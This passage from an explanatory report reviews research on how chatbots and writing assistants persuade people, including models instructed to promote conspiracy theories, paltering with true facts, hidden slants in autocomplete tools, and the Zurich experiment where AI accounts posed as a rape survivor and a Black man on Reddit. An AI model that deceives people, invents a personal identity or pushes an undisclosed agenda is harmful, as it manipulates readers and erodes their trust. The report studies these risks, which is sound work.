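| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about equally effective at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories until the team told it to be truthful. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, as the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. But debunking produced large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

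The comparison is limited because these participants were undecided. The 2024 experiments showed that a chatbot could sway believers, but these results do not show that one could convert a firm sceptic. The team also had to correct the false claims straight after each conversation, so it could not measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. The drop was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Sometimes it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

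When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It persuaded people largely by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Even in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, where a fact-checker would find little to object to, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points.

Only an honest operator will add such an instruction, so it would be better if developers built the restraint into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggests that they can. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for their theory. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly promoted the theory as instructed. These models now have successors, which may behave differently.

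After a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, the team told participants that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people almost 6 points more sceptical than at the start. The conditions were close to ideal for a correction, since it came immediately and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's prompt. Outside a laboratory, only the operator would have both. A public reply is safer than a private chat in one respect, because anyone who sees it can answer it.

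Promoting a conspiracy theory changed what people were willing to post much less than debunking it did, even with the models that changed beliefs most. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude, one of the most persuasive models, promoted a theory, willingness to post in favour rose by 8.8 points, which was not quite significant. Lies that persuade people in private may therefore spread less than the change in their beliefs would suggest, though the experiment measured stated intentions, not real posts.

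### More persuasive and less accurate

Most hidden agendas would concern ordinary policy questions, which have respectable arguments on both sides, rather than conspiracy theories such as chemtrails. The largest study of how chatbots persuade people on such questions is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

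Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100, talk to a model for about nine minutes, and rate the statements again. They compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. They also varied the model's size, its training, the personal information it received and the technique recommended in its prompt.

Providing facts was again the most persuasive technique. Models prompted to give plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to norms were less effective than facts, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple prompt. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That estimate is imprecise and comes from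 comparing only eight kinds of prompt, but it fits the result in *Just the Facts*, where removing the facts removed much of the effect.

Training for persuasion also made the chatbots more persuasive. The team used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method resembles Kronfeld and colleagues' ranking of drafts, but it learned from real changes of opinion instead of simulated users. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Because Llama 3.1 8B is small and freely available, an operator would not need much money to do the same.

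Giving a model details such as the participant's age, politics and initial opinion added an average of only 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the most errors. Overall, the checkers rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But when the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations the team's analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation and moved people by 15.9 points. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

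Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that lies persuade better than the truth. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that lies have no advantage. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, yet it promoted conspiracy theories at least as well.

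A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. If so, a model can be both persuasive and accurate when enough true facts support its case. In the conspiracy experiments, having to be truthful barely weakened the model's effect when it debunked conspiracy theories, but removed most of its effect when it promoted them, because it had far fewer true facts to use. An instruction to be accurate is therefore a good defence against an operator who wants people to believe something false, but a poor one against the housing company behind Good Neighbours, which could find plenty of true points in favour of a new estate.

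### From a persuasive chatbot to a hidden agenda

These experiments support an argument about automated replies to hate speech that runs as follows:

1. Language models can shift people's beliefs.
2. The operator chooses the direction.
3. Readers cannot easily check many claims at once.
4. So an operator can use a reply system to serve an undisclosed agenda.

**It is well established that language models can shift the beliefs of people who agree to a conversation.** According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), chatbots are now more persuasive in writing than skilled human persuaders, a group that included four world champion debaters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that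 changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so someone could come to think better of a group and still post abuse about it.

**The finding that the operator chooses the direction also holds up well.** In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or one that favoured Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. GPT-5.2 is an exception because it resisted spreading falsehoods, but that doesn't show it would resist every cause an operator might have. An operator who meets resistance can also switch to another model.

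**Readers cannot easily check many claims at once.** The evidence for this is suggestive but less direct, because none of these experiments measured how hard people tried to check. GPT-4o made about 12 concrete factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted five to six minutes. In the first experiment, people found it about equally unbiased whether it promoted or debunked a theory. A usually accurate model can still mislead people about the cases it gets wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a model that spotted 90% of false headlines, yet its advice could still make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

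A chatbot meant to debunk conspiracy theories can lead someone to a true conclusion partly with a misleading argument. In an interview that To Vima carried, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the method, described a participant who believed that Jews control the media and cited Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. The chatbot answered that institutional investors and a board control the company, rather than Zuckerberg alone. That is misleading, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The conspiracy theory is still false, and the participant's belief in it fell from 89 to 20.

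A two-sentence reply is easier to check than a nine-minute conversation because it contains far fewer claims, but the chatbot also loses its best technique, which is making many claims. However, an operator with a hidden agenda may not mind if people check, since a true line like the one about the flood wardens would pass a fact-check.

It is therefore possible for an operator to use a reply system to serve an undisclosed agenda. Whether it would work well depends on how closely the agenda is tied to what the reply says. These chatbots all argued directly for the view that the researchers wanted people to adopt, whereas Good Neighbours argues about Lithuanians in the hope that readers will also warm to the estate.

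The experiments suggest that persuasion usually doesn't spread far from one subject to another. In the ADL study, people's belief in a theory about Jews fell by 13 points, but their overall view of Jews barely changed. In the 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed fell by only about 3 points. After the Kirk conversations, the team found no significant effect on beliefs about a different attack a few weeks later. So a sponsor would probably do better to add a sentence about the estate to the reply, but this would also make the agenda easier to spot.

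It is also unclear how much the sponsor gains by hiding. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds made little difference, which suggests that labels disclosing only that a machine wrote a message may do little too. But "This AI will try to persuade you" gives readers much less information than "A housing company paid for this reply."

### Willing participants and uninvited replies

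The main objection to applying these findings to counterspeech is that the participants were volunteers. Obermaier and colleagues cite the 2024 conspiracy experiments when they suggest that AI could act as a counterspeaker itself, but people in those experiments also chose the belief they discussed and talked about it in private. The person who complained about the Lithuanians would get a short public reply from a stranger without having asked for one.

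The length of the exchange seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Just the Facts*, replacing the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant's beliefs did not substantially reduce the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but their figures imply that the message alone still moved people by about 7 points. On the Trump and Kirk theories, a conversation clearly worked better than a list of the known facts, but the list was not tailored to each participant.

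One message can therefore be enough, at least if it addresses the reader's own reasons. The researchers asked participants to write those reasons down, but a reply bot may have only one bitter sentence to work from. Two hundred words is also much longer than most social media replies.

Whether people want the conversation probably matters more. Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). A reply bot can reach people who didn't ask to talk to it, but they may resent it. The experiment on X is the best evidence of how they respond, but it measured what people posted and not what they believed. Some people do keep arguing, as harassers did with Marcus Hutchins's bot, though that bot was not trying to change anyone's mind.

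In the To Vima interview, Rand said that new experiments had found a condescending chatbot somewhat less effective than a neutral or friendly one, but only when people knew that it was an AI. When they thought they were talking to an expert, condescension did not make it less effective. Replies to hate speech often scold, so an operator might get better results by passing the bot off as a person, which would also make it more deceptive.

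Bystanders may be easier to persuade than the person who posted the hate speech, because they have less to defend. USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment closer to their situation, in which 1,450 Republicans scrolled through a simulated feed of posts endorsing statements by Trump, most of them false. AI fact-checks looked like the most promising way to reduce their engagement. The participants had not asked for a debate, but they knew they were in a study.

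Real bystanders may never see the reply. X users can ask Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to check a post, and its answer appears publicly underneath. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 169,137 such exchanges, that the answers often reach only small audiences. An operator could make up for this by posting thousands of replies, each of which might have a tiny effect on a few people. None of these experiments tested whether those effects add up, which would require showing bystanders slanted replies over weeks or months and measuring their views on the sponsor's cause.

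## Writing assistants that change the opinions of the people who use them

Much AI-written counterspeech goes out under the name of a person who has read the draft and perhaps edited it. The tool can therefore influence that person as well as the people who later see the reply. Suppose Good Neighbours stops posting automatically and gives its volunteers a drafting tool, with the housing company's brochure still in the hidden prompt. A volunteer who comes to like the estate after weeks of suggestions will defend it sincerely from a real account with an established history, so the company would no longer need the invented "Rūta".

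### An assistant with a hidden slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested continuations whenever they paused. They could accept its words with the tab key or ignore them.

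The team gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group of writers, why it is bad. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to drift toward the writer's view, so the team inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges later rated 86% of the full-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side.

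People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. They also answered differently in a survey afterwards, which they took without the assistant. Of those who used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only about six minutes.

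Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of writers whose view it supported said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. That rose to 30% among writers whose view it opposed, but more than half of them still called it balanced. So a volunteer who agrees with a tool about the Lithuanian families may have little reason to look closely at its other suggestions.

### Warning people did not help

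*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help, and their views moved less. The fullest news account is *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

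The 2023 study had not recorded people's opinions beforehand, so in the second experiment the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people with a slanted assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's views did not change. As in 2023, most people saw nothing wrong with the suggestions, and roughly three-quarters called them "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

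The team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiment could have been too small to detect a slight benefit, but forewarning also made little difference in *Just the Facts*.

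The wording of the warning might matter. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, whereas Science News likens it to the much vaguer standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A volunteer would not learn from either warning that a housing company had supplied the material. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each suggestion to work. Correcting the content, as the second chatbot did in the conspiracy experiments, might work better than warning of bias, but it would be harder when the suggestions are true but one-sided.

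### Slants that someone chose and slants left by training

In all these writing experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant, as an operator with an undisclosed agenda would. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) did the same with a chatbot in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

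In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who got the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who got the liberal model raised education by 5.0% and cut public safety by 6.6%. The models used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised, for example, citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised an equitable society.

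In the other task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics. One was multifamily housing, which Fisher and colleagues classed as a cause that liberals typically support. The conservative model reduced support for the liberal causes, but the liberal model raised it no more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model already raised support. A housing company might therefore gain little by slanting a model that already moves people toward its position.

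About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised the bias, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who did not. This is weaker evidence than the failed warnings because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

A model can also lean one way because of its training, even if nobody at the charity or company using it intends this. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 of them picked Biden every time. The team then recruited 935 registered American voters. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges, and 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The team did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

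Biden's lead among those who talked to a model grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, while their average leaning toward him rose only from 50.8% to 52.4%. The lead grew more because the team counted anyone who leaned even slightly toward a candidate as that candidate's voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50% to 51% added a whole vote. Compared with the control group, the models raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

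Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell what about the conversations caused this. The effect did not clearly increase with the size of the slant. GPT-4 gave the least pro-Biden answers of the three models but had the largest estimated effect, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Some Trump supporters reacted against the models and supported him more firmly.

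Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, link the change in users' opinions more directly to the model. In their randomised experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position. They also compared 43 models and found that overall scores looked moderate because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled each other out. A charity could therefore choose a model for its moderate overall score and still get one with strongly partisan positions on immigration.

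Before using a model, the charity could check which way the model leans. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues with thousands of templates drawn from real requests, making about 2.5 million prompts that test how a model writes about each issue. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may lean differently, so the charity would need to test the model it uses.

A slant that a writing assistant picks up in training differs from an undisclosed agenda because nobody has an aim to hide, though the two may feel the same to the volunteer using it. A charity that never checks its tool could still be at fault under accounts of manipulation that include carelessness.

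### Why people's opinions change

People may accept suggestions to save effort, which explains part of what they wrote in the 2023 experiment. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned further toward the assistant's side than those by people who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers' posts still leaned that way, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Saving effort also cannot directly explain the survey answers, because people had no suggestions to accept when they answered.

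Even if saving effort were the whole explanation, the public would still read opinions that the senders did not quite hold. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines the separate problem of how AI help changes readers' perceptions of a writer's views.

People may also find the suggested arguments convincing. Reading the arguments in a list did not work as well as the assistant, which suggests that this is not the only reason opinions changed. However, people may skim a list, whereas a suggestion arrives just when they are looking for something to say. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, rather than shifting gradually as they would if the arguments were persuading people. This evidence is not very strong, since the first sentence could contain words the writer had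 accepted from the assistant.

People may also come to believe what they have written. Psychologists have long found that people asked to argue for a view can move closer to it. They may change their opinion to avoid the discomfort of having said something they don't believe, or they may infer their opinion from their own words. This would explain why writing with the assistant had more effect than reading a list.

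Self-persuasion is harder to reconcile with the results for the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words in the standardised testing experiment. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci says less clearly that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could refer to the average for all participants. People who accepted no suggestions may also have persuaded themselves by writing their own sentences on the themes the assistant raised.

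The data therefore show that saved effort cannot fully explain the change in opinion, and they suggest that reading the arguments cannot either. They cannot show how much of the change comes from the suggestions and how much from the writing. A direct test would show everyone the same suggestions as they typed but let only half the participants insert the text.

The answer would affect how a charity should design its tool. If writing is what changes people's minds, volunteers could protect themselves by rewriting the draft. If seeing the suggestions is enough, they would need to decide what they think before opening the tool. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Obermaier and colleagues suggest reading a message aloud, or imagining sending it to a beloved relative. This might catch a sentence that sounds wrong, but probably not an opinion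 the writer has already adopted.

### What counterspeakers want from AI

Counterspeakers might refuse an AI's suggestions. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten activists with two to ten years' experience and surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all of them American. The activists were interested in help with finding hate speech but wanted full control over how they responded. Many people in both groups worried that AI would make their replies less authentic. One survey participant wanted to say what they felt, "not what an AI tells me to feel", and another did not want an AI's bias to affect their posts. A counterspeaker from Cameroon objected that the models learn from Western data and that hate speech in Cameroon is different.

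Facts were more welcome in the survey, where 58% said a tool that suggests them would be useful and 66% liked the idea of a bot that supplies relevant ones. So counterspeakers would probably reject a draft that told them how to feel about the estate, but many would accept a true sentence about how many local families it would house. They would find it hard to spot a slant in the choice of facts.

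Some people would also rely on the tool more than others. Among survey participants who had seen hate speech, 22% said they had sometimes stayed silent because they did not know what to say. They have the most to gain from a drafting tool and presumably the fewest ideas of their own to weigh against its suggestions. One participant liked the idea that they could blame the AI if a reply went wrong. However, these were reactions to imagined tools in 2023, and people may act differently with a finished draft in front of them.

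No experiment appears to have tested whether a slanted assistant changes counterspeakers' opinions. The results above may not fully apply to them, because counterspeakers often have firm views about hate speech, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately avoided a topic on which people were entrenched. An assistant is unlikely to persuade a volunteer to stop defending the Lithuanian families. It could more easily change the volunteer's views on matters they have barely thought about, such as the estate, or make a flattering stereotype seem true by suggesting it repeatedly. But these experiments measured political opinions, not beliefs about groups, and each involved only brief use of the AI, so we don't know whether the effect would grow or fade over a hundred short replies.

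Studies of counterspeech tools have concentrated on questions other than whether the tools change their users' opinions. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* describes a study in which ten people answered three hateful posts alone and then again with a tool that gave them three editable suggestions. The researchers looked at the quality of the replies, the time they took and whether people felt the words were their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) describes CounterQuill, which teaches people about hate speech and has them brainstorm before an AI helps with the draft. The researchers interviewed users about how they saw the replies they had co-written.

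Both tools ask for the user's own ideas first, which is sensible and might limit the tool's influence. In the in-browser study, people linked their sense of control to contributing ideas, choosing between suggestions and making small edits. That sense of control is valuable, but it does not show that their opinions were unaffected. Most people who used Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistant did not think it had influenced them.

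## The covert AI commenters on Reddit's r/changemyview

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich invented many witnesses like "Rūta". Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran 34 Reddit accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One account wrote as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Members did not know that AI had written the comments or that researchers were experimenting on them.

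The topics ranged from dangerous dogs to housing costs and the Middle East, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The study was therefore not a test of counterspeech, but an operator who answers hate speech could copy its method of hiding that AI wrote the comments and inventing a human author.

### How the system wrote a comment

The team described its method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which it later withdrew. A model first screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

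- Generic replies used only the post itself.
- Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum before.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the first two kinds. For every post, the system produced 16 candidate replies and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winning comment, which usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post.

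Kronfeld and colleagues also had an automated system choose among drafts, though they tested theirs on simulated users. The Zurich judge presumably selected the most convincing reply. A made-up life story can help a comment get selected on that basis, whether or not anyone asked the models to invent one.

### What the deltas show

The person who starts a discussion can award a "delta" (∆), named after the mathematical symbol for change, to anyone whose reply persuades them to reconsider. Even a partial change of mind can earn one. In one discussion in the draft, the poster wanted to pay teachers more if they taught subjects with staff shortages. A commenter warned that this would cause resentment between departments, and received a delta and thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored.

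The team counted how many replies earned a delta. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each rate is. The last column compares each rate with the rates of individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment.

| Kind of reply | Earned a delta | Plausible range | Did better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% of users |
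| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% of users |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% of users |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

Profiling the posters achieved little or nothing, since personalised replies did only about one percentage point better than generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personal details added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. The model trained on the forum's winning comments did worst of the three, though still better than the average person.

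There are several reasons to think the real gap between AI and human replies is smaller than the very large one in the table. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded those that later disappeared from the forum. People who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, so excluding their posts could inflate the AI's success rate. The team did not report whether it also excluded such posts from the human figure.

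If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 replies earned roughly 70 deltas. If none of the other replies earned any, the overall success rate would have been about 7%, still more than double the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. So the AI probably did better than the average commenter, but the draft's headline claim of "three to six times" better may overstate the difference.

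Comparing the AI with the average commenter also favors the AI, because the human rate covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who dashed off a sentence, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 other candidates. The comparison with experienced users is fairer. The generic replies still did better than 96.5% of people who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the community-aligned ones did better than 75.4%. The team also reported that the results held after it accounted for how quickly the AI replied.

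Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, a critique from the University of Melbourne, faults the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Some of the accounts that awarded deltas could have been bots. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy on a forum built around the practice, and nobody checked a month later whether the people who awarded them still held their new views.

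The people on r/changemyview had also volunteered to hear the other side. Ho (2025), reporting for the Washington Post, quoted the forum's description of itself as a place for an opinion "you accept may be flawed". Someone who has just complained about the Lithuanians does not accept that their view may be flawed. The results therefore apply more to an open-minded bystander than to someone who writes a hateful post, though this is a guess because the team measured no bystanders.

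### Hiding the speaker and hiding the aim

The bots hid their identity but not their aim of changing people's minds, since every direct reply to a post on r/changemyview has to challenge it. They argued against whatever opinion someone had posted, so the experiment did not push the forum as a whole in any one direction. An operator like the one behind Good Neighbours would also hide the aim to persuade.

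Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot with a hidden persuasive aim could change people's views. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

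Kalla's study is the closest yet to the long test that the conspiracy experiments lacked, and its result is reassuring. The result may only reflect how rarely people bring up economic policy with a chatbot, but a sponsor with a hidden cause would also find that its subject rarely came up. Few arguments about immigrants, for example, lead naturally to a housing estate. However, Kalla's participants were using a chatbot rather than reading what seemed to be other people's comments, so his result does not show how much an AI posing as a witness could sway people.

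### How an invented identity persuades

The account that posed as a Black man was called genevievestrome. In a comment that 404 Media reproduced, it claimed to speak "as a Black man" and wrote that being Black was a fine topic for a "victim game / deflection game", and that algorithms and media corporations had made Black Lives Matter go viral.

This criticism would sound hostile from an anonymous stranger, but it seems to rest on experience when the commenter says he is a Black man. It also sounds like an admission, because people usually have a reason when they criticise a movement that campaigns for them. A reader who would have called a white commenter prejudiced may hesitate to reply at all. The account used the credibility that readers give to Black people's testimony about their own lives, without those people's consent.

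The comment also falsely presented its opinion as a Black person's. Anyone who believed it thought that one more Black person agrees that Black people play the victim, and a stereotype is harder to dismiss when a member of the group appears to confirm it. Some Black people do oppose Black Lives Matter, but the comment gave readers false evidence about how many do and why. One comment of this kind hardly matters, but an operator could post thousands.

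Other accounts made claims about groups in the same way. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posed as a survivor of statutory rape and wrote that he was "not especially traumatized" and that women suffer sexual violence more often and worse. A real survivor is entitled to describe his own life like that, but this was an AI-generated claim about how abused boys feel. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, another account posed as a domestic violence counsellor and claimed that the most vulnerable women are those "sheltered by overprotective parents". Readers would think an invented counsellor had noticed this pattern over years of work with clients.

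The comment about teachers' pay would be just as good from anyone, but testimony relies on the speaker's own experience as evidence. People can also lie about themselves on a pseudonymous forum, but they have to keep up one story, while software can invent a different persona to suit each discussion.

The same reasoning applies when the invented person defends the group. If "Rūta" wrote that Lithuanians like her work hard and never ask for anything, she would confirm a flattering stereotype, and readers would believe it more readily because they thought she was Lithuanian. Real Lithuanians who do ask for something might then look ungrateful.

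### How common the invented identities were

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed its 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words.

That is 251 fewer than the 1,783 comments the researchers reported in their statement on Reddit. Nobody seems to have explained the gap fully. The archive has one account fewer than the 34 in the experiment, and some comments had probably disappeared before anyone collected them. The draft's figure of 1,061 is lower still because it counts posts the team had answered, and the experiment was still running at the time.

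Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label every comment. These are the main results:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Referred to someone's identity or claimed one | 67.2% |
| Referred to someone's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity | 42.9% |
| Cited an outside authority, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Cited formal credentials | 3.9% |

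Jaidka and Ahmed define "targeting" as referring to an identity of the person the bot was answering, but their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The 67.2% figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the comments exploited something about the reader or came from a false persona. The 42.9% of comments that claimed an identity is a better measure of how often the bots made one up, though it includes mild claims as well as serious ones.

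The share that appealed to personal experience is arguably worse. A language model has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments contained a false claim. The bots rarely cited degrees or job titles. They more often claimed first-hand experience, which is harder to check and makes a commenter sound like an ordinary person.

The model also checked the comments for eight mental shortcuts that can mislead people. It labeled 40.5% of them as relying on "representativeness", which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. This includes arguing from stereotypes, but also arguing from a coherent story. One commenter used a favorable stereotype, praising construction workers for explaining social issues better than political analysts do and reasoning that a plumber probably understands local government's failings. Another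 comment with the same label explained what the term "First Nations" means, and the part that Jaidka and Ahmed quote contains no obvious stereotype. So some of the 40.5% argued from stereotypes, but the analysis cannot show how many.

The abstract lists confirmation bias first among the shortcuts the bots used, but the model found it in only 24.4% of comments, less often than four others. Availability, which means treating vivid examples as if they were typical, was the most common at 43.8%.

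A language model's labels are not obviously worse than a person's. Two people checked 400 of the mental-shortcut labels and agreed with about 95% of them. But Jaidka and Ahmed had already used the same sample to improve their instructions, so they treat that figure as an upper limit. The researchers checked the identity labels less thoroughly, reviewing 100 cases and finding no systematic errors.

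It is harder to say whether the bots behaved differently from people, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not label human comments from the same discussions. They relied on earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human comments made no claim to authority, and that those that did cited experience more than outside sources. They also treated the bots' disagreement, in 93.3% of comments, as unlike human behaviour. But the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post, so one would expect a high figure from anyone who follows the rules.

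The archive also cannot show whether the false identities helped, because it does not record which of the three methods produced a comment, and the Zurich team never tested the same argument with and without an invented speaker. The bots may have won their deltas mostly by being quick and thorough. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) traced AI's advantage over skilled persuaders to how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the same was true on r/changemyview, inventing identities such as trauma victims may not have made the comments more persuasive.

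### The researchers' defence

The researchers said they had studied persuasion "in an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that telling people would have made the study impossible. They also said they had read every comment before it went up to make sure it was not harmful.

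The team's argument about realism deserves some weight. The team pointed out in its draft that most research on AI persuasion uses paid participants who know they are being watched. Kalla's result suggests that such conditions can matter a great deal, because persuasion in everyday use was very different from persuasion in a single arranged conversation. It is also useful to know what people who want to manipulate a forum could do, since they will not ask for consent.

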